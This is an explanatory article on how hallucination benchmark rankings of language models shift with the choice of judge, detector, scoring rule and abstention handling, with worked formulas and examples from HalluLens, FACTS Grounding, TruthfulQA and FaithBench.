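# How stable are hallucination benchmark rankings across judges and task formats?

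## What a hallucination benchmark measures and how to tell whether its ranking is stable

A hallucination benchmark measures how often a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, states things that are false or that its sources do not support. The testers give many models the same tasks, label the answers and publish each model's hallucination rate as a percentage. Sorting the models by this rate gives a ranking.

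Both the percentage and the order depend on testers' decisions about which questions to ask, who or what checks the answers, and how to treat a model that declines to answer. Testers could reasonably have made most of these decisions differently. A ranking is stable if the same models stay in the same order when testers make a different reasonable choice.

### Hallucination, faithfulness and factuality

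A hallucination, in the broad sense, is a statement by a model that is false or unsupported by the source the model should have relied on. This definition covers failures of faithfulness, which is agreement with a document the model was given, and failures of factuality, which is agreement with the world when the model was given no document. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each. In the faithfulness example, a model summarizing a news report writes that a company exceeded analysts' revenue expectations, when the report says it missed them. In the factuality example, a user asks who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature without attaching a document, and the model names Haruki Murakami instead of the winner, Jon Fosse.

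An answer can be factually correct but unfaithful to its source. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives the example of a text that dates Google's founding to 2001 and a model that answers 1998. A summarization benchmark would count that answer as a hallucination, but a general-knowledge quiz would not. Liu and colleagues trace the split to the history of the word "hallucination". Machine translation researchers first used it for translations unrelated to the source sentence. Summarization researchers then applied it to any passage the document did not support, even a true one, and as models began to answer from memory, it spread to factual errors in general. Liu and colleagues want every benchmark to specify what counts as the truth, how much of it the model has access to, and which source takes precedence when two conflict.

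Other researchers define hallucination more narrowly. In the benchmark paper *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) count only output that is inconsistent with the model's input or its training data. By that definition, a model that repeats a falsehood it learned in training has made a factual error but has not hallucinated. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) count only confident errors, so "I am not sure, but maybe 1987" is not a hallucination even if the year is wrong. They reviewed papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, and found that only 35% defined the term as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so. Two published hallucination rates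 may therefore measure different things.

### From questions to a percentage

PreciseWikiQA, a short-answer test within HalluLens, is a convenient example of the whole procedure because its makers documented each step.

Bang and colleagues drew 5,000 Wikipedia pages, 500 from each of ten difficulty bands, with obscure pages counting as hard. A language model wrote a question for each page and a reference answer of a few words. The mix of difficulties affects both the hallucination rates and the comparison between models. According to the preprint version, *HalluLens* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o hallucinated more on obscure subjects, while the rate of Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model from Meta, stayed about the same. A larger share of obscure pages would therefore have widened the gap between the two. The researchers also checked a subset of the reference answers and found that 2.8% were wrong,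 which means that a correct answer to one of those questions is counted as a hallucination. That error rate is low for the field. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey, cites a review of nine widely used benchmarks, none of them specifically about hallucination, in which the share of invalid questions ranged from 2% to 42%.

The testers next write the prompt. Adding one line that invites the model to answer "I don't know" can turn some wrong guesses into refusals. The testers then choose a version of each model, its settings and the number of runs, and collect the answers. Bang and colleagues tested 13 models and averaged three runs. The standard deviation between runs was about one percentage point on average, and the models' relative order stayed the same.

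Testing thirteen models on 5,000 questions produces 65,000 answers per run, too many for people to read. Testers instead use a *judge*, a language model instructed to decide whether another model's output contains a hallucination, or a *detector*, a smaller model trained only to score whether a source supports a text. The judge for PreciseWikiQA was Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which was also one of the thirteen models tested. It first decided whether a reply was an abstention, meaning that the model declined to answer or said it did not know. It then marked the other replies as correct, incorrect or unverifiable, and the last two labels counted as hallucinations. In the researchers' own check, the judge was right about abstention 96.67% of the time and about correctness 95.56% of the time. Those rates are good, but the remaining errors could still affect the order of models with close scores,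 such as Mistral Nemo and Gemma 2 9B, which finished half a point apart.

The remaining choices are how to treat abstentions and which total to divide by. Bang and colleagues divided by attempted answers, which put the small Llama-3.1-8B slightly behind GPT-4o, with hallucination rates of 48% and 45%. Dividing the same labels by all questions gives about 8% for the Llama model, which refused 83% of the time, and 43% for GPT-4o.

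### Rates, rankings and Kendall's τ

A change in any of these steps can move every model's rate without changing the ranking. If a stricter judge doubles every rate, the old percentages no longer hold, but a buyer looking for the model that hallucinates least would still pick the same one. In other cases, the rates shift by only half a point and two close competitors swap places.

The order needs a measure of its own, and the usual one is Kendall's τ (tau), which the statistician Maurice Kendall developed in 1938. Take five models. They form ten pairs. For each pair, check whether the same model comes out ahead in both rankings, say under the old judge and under the new one. If eight pairs agree and two come out reversed,

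τ = (8 − 2) / 10 = 0.6.

Identical rankings give 1, exactly opposite rankings give −1, and a value near 0 means that one ranking is almost no help in predicting the other.

On a short leaderboard, τ changes in coarse steps. With five models, each reversed pair lowers it by 0.2. τ also gives every reversal the same weight, wherever in the list it falls. If the original order is A, B, C, D, E, then the orders A, C, B, E, D and B, A, C, E, D both give a τ of 0.6, but only the second moves model A out of first place. τ is therefore best read together with the name of the top model in each list.

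### How a judge's mistakes reach the ranking

A judge makes two kinds of mistake. It misses some hallucinations, and it raises false alarms over sound answers. Let p be a model's true hallucination rate, s the share of its hallucinations that the judge catches, and f the false-alarm rate, the share of its sound answers that the judge wrongly flags. The observed rate q is then

q = p·s + (1 − p)·f.

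The first term is the hallucinations caught and the second is the false alarms. The formula can be rearranged as q = f + p·(s − f). If s and f are the same for every model, the observed gap between any two models is the true gap multiplied by (s − f), so the order holds as long as s exceeds f. With s = 0.8 and f = 0.05, for example, true rates of 10% and 14% are measured as 12.5% and 15.5%. The gap shrinks from four points to three, but the better model is still ahead.

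Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that an imperfect judge overstates low rates and understates high ones. For models that rarely hallucinate, false alarms can outnumber correct flags. If a model hallucinates in 1% of its answers, a judge that catches 90% of hallucinations (s = 0.9) and wrongly flags 2% of the other answers (f = 0.02) will report a rate of 2.9%, and about two thirds of its flags will be wrong.

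Rankings become unreliable when the judge catches a larger share of one model's hallucinations than another's. For example, if model A makes glaring errors and model B makes subtle ones, such as a wrong date in an otherwise sound paragraph, the judge might catch 90% of A's hallucinations but only 60% of B's.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate (p) | 10% | 14% |
| Share of hallucinations caught (s) | 0.9 | 0.6 |
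| False-alarm rate (f) | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Observed rate (q) | 10.8% | 10.1% |

False alarms can also make the worse model rank first if the judge flags one model's sound answers more often than the other's. Because most answers are sound, a smaller difference between models is enough here than with missed hallucinations. Suppose two models hallucinate in 10% and 12% of their answers, and the judge catches 90% of hallucinations from both. If it wrongly flags 4% of the first model's sound answers and 2% of the second's, both models have a measured rate of about 12.6%.

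A single accuracy figure for the judge does not reveal this. The judge in the table labels 97% of A's answers correctly and 93% of B's, or about 95% overall, much like the judge in HalluLens. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) draws the same point from epidemiology, where a medical test that works better in one group than in another biases the comparison between them. The bias depends on the difference in error between the groups.

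### Correcting for judge error

Someone who knows s and f can work backwards from the observed rate:

p = (q − f) / (s − f).

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 article on screening tests. For the table, it gives 10% for A and 14% for B. In practice nobody knows s and f, so Lee and colleagues estimate them from a calibration set, a sample of answers that both people and the judge have labelled. They also derive a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from that sample. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the same correction. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains that the estimator fails when s equals f, which makes the denominator zero. The judge then flags sound and hallucinated answers equally often, so its labels carry no information about which answers are hallucinated. When s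 is only slightly above f, small errors in either one produce large errors in p.

Calibrating the judge once and applying the same correction to every model on the leaderboard cannot change the ranking. A correction with one shared s and one shared f is a linear rescaling, so it keeps the models in the same order and widens the gaps between them. If testers used the average s of 0.75 for both models in the table, A would come out at 12.1% and B at 11.1%, which is still the wrong order, with a wider gap than before.

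*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case in which judges reversed the order of two real models. It compares two open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam whose answer key gives the true scores. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind, and another, Gemma 4 31B, put it 11.5 points behind. The judges were far worse at assessing Gemma's answers than Qwen's. For Mistral Large, s − f was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's, where 0 is no better than chance. Correction with shared calibration increased the false deficits to 33.0 and 21.8 points. A different method, which starts from human labels of each model's own answers and uses the judge only to reduce noise, correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at 13 to 15 points.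 Biology was chosen as the bad case. The judges did much better in mathematics, though they still turned a true gap of 0.3 points into an apparent one of about four. These are accuracy scores on an exam, but the formula applies to hallucination labels in the same way.

Lee and colleagues tested how often judge error changes a whole ranking, using data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous replies. They ranked six models by human votes and again by a language-model judge's verdicts, over 100 random splits of the data. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the raw verdicts never reproduced the human order, and the average τ was 0.867. Six models form 15 pairs, and one reversed pair gives (14 − 1)/15 = 0.867, so the judge reversed one pair every time. Correction recovered the full order in 37% of splits. With GPT-4.1, the raw verdicts gave the right order in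 86% of splits, but correction from a small calibration set reduced that to 46%, because noise in the estimates of s and f added more error than the correction removed. When the researchers set aside 40% of the data for calibration instead of 10%, correction helped again, giving the right order in 75% of splits against 61% for the raw verdicts.

Correction therefore takes a lot of human labelling. In one setting that Lee and colleagues work through, testers need about 200 labelled answers to narrow the confidence interval to under ten points, which is still far too wide to separate neighbouring models on most leaderboards. Testers also cannot assume that the same labels will work for the next model. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026), which studies models that carry out tasks in many steps, concludes that a judge's error rates cannot in general be carried over from one agent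 to another.

### Sampling error

Even with a perfect judge, hallucination rates would depend partly on chance, because a benchmark contains a limited number of questions and another set of the same kind would give slightly different rates. Miller (2024) shows how to calculate this uncertainty in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. For a rate p measured on n independent responses, the standard error is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. The standard error of the difference between two models is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that.

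If one model hallucinates in 10% of 1,000 responses and another in 12% of 1,000, the margin of error on the difference is about ±2.7 points. That is wider than the two-point gap, so we can't tell which model is better. With 7,700 responses each, the margin falls to about ±1.0 points, which is smaller than the gap. Some rank changes between two editions of a leaderboard are this kind of noise and aren't caused by the models or the judge.

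On most benchmarks, both models answer the same questions and tend to get the same ones wrong, so Miller recommends comparing them question by question. If their scores have a correlation of 0.5, the margin of error on 1,000 shared questions drops from 2.7 points to about 1.9, just enough to separate 10% from 12%. Questions that come in groups widen the margin. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent. A hallucination benchmark that checks twenty claims from one reply, or asks several questions about one document, likewise has fewer independent observations than claims or questions.

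The margin also depends on what the reader wants to know. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. Some pairs of models differ significantly on the benchmark's questions but not on the wider set. A buyer usually needs to know the accuracy on the wider set, because their own questions will not be the ones in the benchmark.

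Adding questions to a benchmark reduces sampling error but not the error that comes from the choice of judge. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, measured the sources of variation in AILuminate, a safety benchmark, using 141 responses from four chat models and a panel of three judges. The choice of judge, together with judges' differences over particular items and prompts, accounted for 73% of the variance in the average score, while prompt wording by itself accounted for less than 0.5%. In this application and one on political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small. A misleading difference in scores can therefore have a small margin of error when a larger test uses a single judge. For the safety benchmark, Messing estimated that using three judges and three prompt wordings instead of one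 of each would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost.

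## Swapping the judge while the answers stay the same

Testers can measure how much a judge affects a ranking by storing a set of answers and having a second judge label them. Because the answers stay the same, any change in the rates or the order comes from the judge or from the scoring rule, which turns the judge's verdicts into a percentage.

### Two judges and three scoring rules on TruthfulQA

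The 2026 preprint *The Scoring Problem in Multi-Model LLM Benchmarks* varied both the judge and the scoring rule. Five models, including GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Meta's Llama 70B, answered 790 questions from TruthfulQA. This 2021 test asks about things many people get wrong, such as what happens to someone who eats watermelon seeds. Two judges, one of them Claude, labelled the 3,950 responses, and the researchers applied three scoring rules to each judge's labels, giving six conditions.

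The rules differ in how they treat three kinds of response. In an *epistemic abstention*, the model says it does not know. In a *policy refusal*, it declines because its developer trained it to avoid the subject, as some models do with requests for legal advice. An *ambiguous* response is one on which the judge reached no clear verdict, so this category depends on the judge as well as the model. The first judge left 22.4% of the responses ambiguous, while Claude left 13.7% of the same responses ambiguous.

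The overall hallucination rate, as a share of all responses, was 8.9% under the most lenient rule and 31.3% under the strictest. The 22.4-point difference exactly matches the share of responses the first judge labeled ambiguous. Apparently the lenient rule counts all of these as sound, the strict rule counts them all as hallucinations, and abstentions and refusals don't affect the difference. Excluding ambiguous responses from the total would give a rate of 11.5%.

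Three annotators then read 100 of the ambiguous responses and found that 77% were hallucinations the judge had missed. The researchers conclude that the true rate is 26.1%, which is 8.9% plus 77% of 22.4%. With only 100 responses, the 77% has a margin of error of about plus or minus eight points, so a range of 24% to 28% would be safer. The estimate also assumes that the judge's clear verdicts are correct, because the annotators read only the ambiguous responses. Even so, the strict rule came much closer to the human labels than the lenient one.

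Individual models' hallucination rates varied widely across the six conditions, from 7.2% to 27.8% for GPT-4o and from 9.8% to 43.8% for Llama 70B. Llama's responses were ambiguous 34% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Claude Sonnet, so the scoring rule accounts for Llama's whole 34.0-point range. Switching to the second judge never pushed its rate outside that range. The judge still matters because it determines how many responses are classed as ambiguous. With Claude as the only judge, switching from the lenient rule to the strict one would have added 13.7 points to the overall rate instead of 22.4.

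The researchers also count five changes in the ranking across the six conditions, though this count doesn't show whether a new model took the lead or two close models traded places. GPT-4o is ahead of Llama at both ends of their ranges, by 2.6 points at the low end and 16.0 at the high end. If each pair of figures comes from a single condition, the margins of error on 790 questions are about 2.7 and 4.7 points. In that case, a buyer using the lenient rule could not tell the two models apart, while one using the strict rule would see a large difference.

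Correcting every model's rate with the same 77% would be risky, because a hundred responses spread over five models is about twenty each, too few to show whether the judge missed more from one model than from another. The models are also old by the standards of late 2026. TruthfulQA's questions and answers have been public for years and may be in the models' training data, in which case the measured rates would understate the rates on new questions. The finding about ambiguous verdicts depends less on the test's age, although a newer judge might return fewer ambiguous verdicts.

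### What to do with "I don't know"

Abstentions had no visible effect on that range, but they can reorder a whole table when some models decline far more often than others. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), which describes four factuality benchmarks from Google, includes figures that show how much. One benchmark, FACTS Parametric, has 2,104 short questions that models answer from memory. The paper reports the share of correct answers and the share of declined questions for each of 15 models, so readers can calculate three different failure rates from the same labels.

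| Model | Declined | Wrong or declined, of all questions | Wrong, of attempted answers | Wrong, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.4% | 23.6% (1st) | 22.4% (1st) | 22.2% (2nd) |
| GPT-5 | 13.3% | 44.3% (5th) | 35.7% (3rd) | 31.0% (3rd) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% | 69.4% (9th) | 67.7% (13th) | 64.3% (13th) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 45.1% | 79.7% (13th) | 62.8% (11th) | 34.6% (5th) |
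| GPT-5 mini | 67.6% | 84.0% (14th) | 50.4% (7th) | 16.4% (1st) |

(The "wrong" columns include any answers the judge could not decide on.) All three rankings use the same answers and the same judge, but GPT-5 mini comes fourteenth, seventh or first, depending on the column. Over all 15 models, Kendall's τ between the first and last rankings is 0.33. Between the last two columns, both of which a vendor could fairly call a hallucination rate, τ is only 0.62 and the leader changes.

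Which column matters most depends on how the model will be used. Someone who will act on the model's answers may care most about the share of questions answered falsely, and can tolerate many refusals. GPT-5 mini's first place is little help to someone who needs answers, since it answered only a third of the questions. Cheng and colleagues use the share of correct answers as their main measure and acknowledge that it rewards guessing. Policy refusals are even harder to score, because a model that refuses to discuss a drug dose may know the dose. Counting that refusal as an abstention treats the model as cautious about facts when it was following a rule about which subjects to discuss.

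### Five judges on two dental coaches

*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, October 2026) comes closer to changing only the judge. The researchers trained two small models to coach dental hygiene students, one built on IBM's Granite 4.1 and the other on Alibaba's Qwen3. Each model wrote feedback on the same 200 scenarios, and five judges read all 400 replies with the same instructions. The judges were told to flag any reply that presented invented or unsupported information as fact, including patient details not given in the scenario.

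| Judge | Qwen coach flagged | Granite coach flagged | Gap in points (95% interval) | Flags no other judge raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 39.0% | 21.5% | 17.5 (9.0 to 26.5) | 39 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 20.0% | 17.0% | 3.0 (−4.5 to 10.5) | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 19.0% | 15.5% | 3.5 (−4.0 to 11.0) | 8 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 14.0% | 11.5% | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 2 |
| Granite-4.2-30B | 4.5% | 3.5% | 1.0 (−3.0 to 5.0) | 3 |

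The rates ranged from 3.5% to 39% and depended more on the judge than on the coach. Switching judges changed the Qwen coach's rate by up to 34.5 percentage points, while the largest gap between the coaches under any one judge was 17.5 points.

All five judges put the coaches in the same order, but this agreement is weaker evidence of a stable ranking than it seems. For four of the judges, the gap between the coaches is two to seven replies out of 200, and the interval includes zero. The judges also read the same replies, so a few bad ones can push all five in the same direction. Eleven of the Qwen coach's replies reached the length limit, and nearly all replies that reached it trailed off into repeated, unrelated or invented text.

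Only GPT-6.1 Sol's flags showed a clear difference between the coaches, with the Qwen coach hallucinating almost twice as often as the Granite coach. The other four judges' flags showed no detectable difference. Runaway replies don't explain GPT-6.1 Sol's result, since the gap was still 16.1 points without them. No other judge supported 39 of GPT-6.1 Sol's flags, about a third of its total, and 29 of those were on the Qwen coach. Without those 39 flags, the rates are 24.5% for the Qwen coach and 16.5% for the Granite coach, and the 8-point gap only just exceeds its margin of error.

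Either GPT-6.1 Sol catches hallucinations that the other judges miss (a higher s in the judge-error formula) or it raises more false alarms (a higher f). DeShong and colleagues cannot tell which, because no dental hygiene expert has graded the replies. The training scenarios were also synthetic and no expert had checked them, so the study provides evidence about judges but little about dental coaching.

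GPT-6.1 Sol also differed from the other judges in more than strictness. It agreed with Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 80.5% of the replies. The totals imply that it flagged 65 replies that Claude passed, and that Claude flagged 13 that GPT-6.1 Sol passed. The gap between their flag rates also varied, so subtracting a fixed number from one judge's rates would not reproduce the other's. The researchers had trained each coach on three amounts of data. For the Granite coach, GPT-6.1 Sol's flag rate was higher than Claude's by 23.5 points for the version trained on the least data, 3.5 for the middle version and 6.0 for the version trained on the full data.

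### FACTS Grounding and its panel

A single judge can be an outlier, so one remedy is to average the scores of several. Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark (Google DeepMind, 2024), which measures faithfulness, does this with judges from rival developers. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,719 prompts, each with a document of up to 32,000 tokens (pieces of words) and a request for a long answer, such as a summary or an explanation. About half of the prompts are private so that developers cannot train on them.

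In the original version, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged every response. They first decided whether it addressed the request. Without this step, a model could score well with a sentence such as "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue", which the document supports but which gives the user no useful information. The benchmark disqualified a response only if all three judges found it inadequate. Each judge then failed any response that contained a claim the document didn't support. The final score is the average of the three judges' pass rates, with disqualified responses counted as failures. Counting them this way moved Gemini 2.0 Flash into first place, ahead of Gemini 1.5 Flash by 83.6% to 82.9%. Before disqualification, Gemini 1.5 Flash led by 85.8% to 85.6%. Both gaps are smaller than the margin of error.

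Jacovi and colleagues publish the scores from each judge separately for nine models. Averaging the public and private prompts gives these pass rates for the top five:

| Model | Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge | GPT-4o as judge | Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge | Panel average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 87.9% (1st) | 77.3% (2nd) | 85.6% (1st) | 83.6% (1st) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 87.7% (2nd) | 78.6% (1st) | 82.5% (3rd) | 82.9% (2nd) |
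| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 87.0% (3rd) | 72.0% (4th) | 81.1% (4th) | 80.0% (3rd) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.7% (5th) | 69.8% (5th) | 83.9% (2nd) | 79.4% (4th) |
| GPT-4o | 85.9% (4th) | 72.8% (3rd) | 77.7% (5th) | 78.8% (5th) |

The judges differ considerably in strictness. Averaged over all nine models, GPT-4o passed 66% of responses and Gemini 1.5 Pro passed 82%. They agree much more closely on how the models rank, with a τ of 0.83 between those two judges, 0.78 between Gemini and Claude, and 0.72 between GPT-4o and Claude. The lower half of the ranking barely changes, and most of the reversals are among the top five models, which a buyer is most likely to be choosing between.

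### Do judges favour their own family?

Two models in the table ranked higher when they judged themselves. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked itself second, while the other two judges ranked it fifth. GPT-4o ranked itself third, while the others ranked it fourth and fifth. Jacovi and colleagues found that judges generally rated their own outputs higher than those of other models, by 3.23% on average.

Individual judges differed from that average. Subtracting each judge's average over the nine models from its scores removes differences in strictness, so a model's score from its own judge can be compared with its scores from the other two. By this measure, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored itself 4.4 points higher than the other judges did, GPT-4o scored itself 3.6 points higher, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored itself no higher. These figures are rough because the individual scores have margins of error of two to three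 points.

Evidence from other studies is mixed. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), two judges, OpenAI's o3-mini-high and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, found the fewest hallucinated responses from Gemini 2.0 Flash. As a judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked o3-mini-high first with 29 hallucinated responses and itself second with 31. In the dental study, DeShong and colleagues tested whether the Qwen judge was more lenient toward the Qwen coach and the Granite judge toward the Granite coach, using the Gemma judge, which belongs to neither family, as the control. They detected no preference. On hallucination flags, the Qwen and Gemma judges differed by half a point in the gap they found between the coaches, but the interval ran from −6.5 to 7.5, so the study could have missed a preference as large as the one in FACTS Grounding.

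They also checked for a subtler kind of favouritism. Claude Sonnet 5 had written the training data for both coaches, so as a judge it might have favoured their answers. If so, its flag rate should have fallen relative to GPT-6.1 Sol's as the coaches trained on more of that data. For the Granite coach, it rose relative to Sol's, and for the Qwen coach, the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

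### What averaging cancels and what it leaves

Suppose every judge adds b points to the score of any model from its own developer. In a panel of three judges from three developers, each of those developers' models gains b/3, and the gains cancel when those models are compared with one another. A model from a fourth developer gains nothing, so it has a disadvantage of b/3, or about 1.1 points if b is the 3.23 points measured in FACTS Grounding.

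Averaging cancels the judges' biases completely only if they are equally biased. By the rough estimates above, the panel average still adds about 1.5 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score, 1.2 to GPT-4o's and none to Gemini 1.5 Pro's. Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o placed third, fourth and fifth, with gaps of 0.6 points between them, so the remaining bias is large enough to affect their order. Averaging is still clearly better than using any one of the three judges alone, because that judge's bias would then count in full.

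Averaging does much less to correct mistakes that all the judges make. When choosing instructions for its judges, the FACTS team compared them with human labels on 402 responses. With the best instructions for each, Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 45% of the responses that people had marked as unsupported, Gemini 1.5 Pro passed 56% and GPT-4o passed 32%. Averaging the judges' pass rates gives the same result as using a single judge with their average error rates on sound and unsupported responses. The panel therefore catches about 55% of unsupported responses, compared with 68% for GPT-4o alone, though GPT-4o also rejects more sound ones.

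The December 2025 revision of the benchmark gives a harsher test of the same judges. Cheng and colleagues compared old and new candidate judges on 320 human-labelled responses. Their precision and recall figures imply that, with the original instructions, GPT-4o passed 71% of the unsupported responses, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 72% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 85%. For the three together, s − f is about 0.13. On responses like these, a true difference of ten points between two models would be measured as little more than one point. All three judges were lenient, so no weighting of their votes could have restored the full difference.

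Smaller gaps between models make a ranking more vulnerable to noise. If all the judges overlook the kind of error that one model makes most, the order itself can be wrong, and a reader may mistake the judges' agreement for confirmation. DeShong and colleagues give the same warning about their own panel. Majority voting has similar limits. In the comparison that included Gemini 2.0 Flash, a vote of three judges often did better than a single judge, but o3-mini-high alone beat the vote on one question-answering dataset.

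### The panel since the 2025 revision

FACTS Grounding now has two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. Cheng and colleagues chose them because they agreed best with the human labels when supported and unsupported responses had equal weight. The weighting matters because 79% of the test responses were supported, so a judge that passed everything would have been right 79% of the time. The new judges are less accurate than that, at 76% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 72% for GPT-5, but they are much better at finding unsupported responses. Gemini 2.5 Flash misses about half of them and GPT-5 about a third, though they also reject 17% and 27% of the supported ones. Their average s − f is 0.36, nearly three times that of the old panel on the same responses.

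The new panel has no judge from Anthropic. If its judges favoured their own model families as much as the first panel's did, models from Google and OpenAI would each gain about 1.6 points over models from other companies. The top four models in the published ranking all come from Google and OpenAI, and the judges themselves are second and third, with 69.9% and 69.6%. Favouritism may have contributed to this, but a 1.6-point preference would explain only about a fifth of the gap between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which is fifth with 62.1%.

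The same team found a panel unnecessary for short answers. On FACTS Parametric, where the judge compares each answer with a reference answer, Cheng and colleagues tried a mixed panel of Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4. The rankings were the same as with Gemini 2.5 Pro alone, so they kept the single judge. This fits the other cases, because judges have much less room to disagree when checking whether "Corpus Christi, Texas" matches a reference than when checking a long reply against a long document.

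Choosing a newer judge does not guarantee better judgments either. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that successive releases of the MiniMax model family did not reliably improve as judges. A different judge performed best on each of its three datasets. The paper tests judges on general response quality, not on hallucination.

### The same order from different verdicts

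The clearest split between short and long answers comes from a change of judge on HalluLens data. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) compared 46 uncertainty estimators, which score how unsure a model is, to find which best predict hallucination, so it ranks estimators rather than models. Some estimators use the probabilities the model gave to its own words, and others use how much its answers vary when it answers the same question several times. The researchers labelled hallucinations on three HalluLens tasks with the benchmark's usual Llama judge, then repeated the labelling with a Qwen model.

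The judges largely agreed on two tasks, short factual questions and questions about things that do not exist. In the third, LongWiki, the models write long replies, and the judge checks each of the roughly 19 to 39 claims per reply, depending on the model. Qwen flagged fewer of these replies as hallucinated than Llama did, but the comparison between estimators hardly changed because the two judges ranked the replies in much the same order.

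Two judges can put every answer in the same order and still rank the models differently, because a model's score is an average over its answers. Suppose the first judge gives model A's two answers 0.9 and 0.3, and both of model B's 0.5, so A leads 0.6 to 0.5. A more lenient second judge gives A's answers 0.95 and 0.4, and both of B's 0.8. The order of the answers is unchanged, but B now leads 0.8 to 0.675.

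*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) gives a procedure for replacing a judge. Before relying on the new judge, the tester has both judges score a fixed set of reference items from the same field. If only the overall level of the scores has changed, the tester can recalibrate the old scores. If the ranking of the items has changed, no conversion formula will recover the new order, so the new judge has to rescore the old items. If the new judge can't distinguish good items from bad ones, the tester should not publish its scores.

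## Same text, different detectors: FaithBench, FaithJudge and a 37-model study

A leaderboard that compares 130 models on 1,000 articles needs 130,000 verdicts. Detectors are much smaller models than judges, so they can produce these verdicts more cheaply. The best-known detector is the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM). Vectara, which sells search and question-answering software to businesses, uses it for its Hallucination Leaderboard.

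### From a score to a verdict

HHEM takes a source and a summary and returns a score from 0 (no support) to 1 (full support). Vectara's *hallucination_evaluation_model*, the web page for the open version, gives an example in which the source says that Mark Wahlberg was a fan of Manny and the text says that Manny was a fan of Mark Wahlberg. HHEM scores the pair 0.05, even though both use the same words.

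Vectara's leaderboard counts a summary as hallucinated if it scores below 0.5. A model's hallucination rate is the number of such summaries divided by the number of articles it summarized, excluding refusals. A different threshold would give different rates. Of the seven example scores on the scoring model's page, three are below 0.1, five are below 0.5 and six are below 0.7. The order of models can change too. Suppose models A and B each summarize 100 articles. Model A has 5 summaries that score below 0.5 and another 10 between 0.5 and 0.6, while model B has 8 below 0.5 and another 2 between 0.5 and 0.6. Model A has the lower hallucination rate at a threshold of 0.5 (5% against 8%) but the higher rate at 0.6 (15% against 10%).

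The version of the detector matters even more. Vectara's *Hallucination Detection* compares the free HHEM-2.1-Open with the commercial HHEM-2.3 on the same texts, including news summaries from RAGTruth, a dataset in which people marked the unsupported parts of models' responses. When these summaries were grouped by article length, the open version caught at most 37.7% of the hallucinated ones in any group, and the commercial version caught at least 75.8%. Vectara sells the commercial version, so it has an interest in this result.

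The open version's catch rate also depended on the type and length of the document. On interview transcripts it fell from 52.6% to 32.8% when the source was longer than 4,608 characters, but on council meeting transcripts it rose from 34.5% to 66.8%. Testers therefore can't use HHEM's error rates on one kind of document to correct its results on another.

### FaithBench: people label the disputed summaries

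*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025), by a team mostly from Vectara, tested detectors on summaries that are hard to judge. The team ran five popular detectors and judges on existing summaries by ten models from eight families, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. They kept passages for which the five tools disagreed on at least seven of the ten summaries. After removing garbled passages, they had 75 passages and 750 summaries.

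Eleven annotators, about half of whom had published research on hallucination, marked the suspect words in each summary and chose one of three labels. An *unwanted* hallucination contradicts the passage or adds something that is neither in it nor true. A *benign* one adds something the passage doesn't support but that is true or sensible, so a reader might welcome it. A *questionable* one is open to reasonable disagreement. Summaries with no marks count as *consistent*, and the others take the worst label any annotator gave.

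Two or three annotators read each summary, first independently and then together to discuss disagreements. Their agreement after discussion, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance), was 0.75 for "consistent" and "unwanted" summaries. It fell to 0.68 when "benign" was a separate category and to 0.58 when "questionable" was a separate category. Before discussion, it was sometimes as low as zero.

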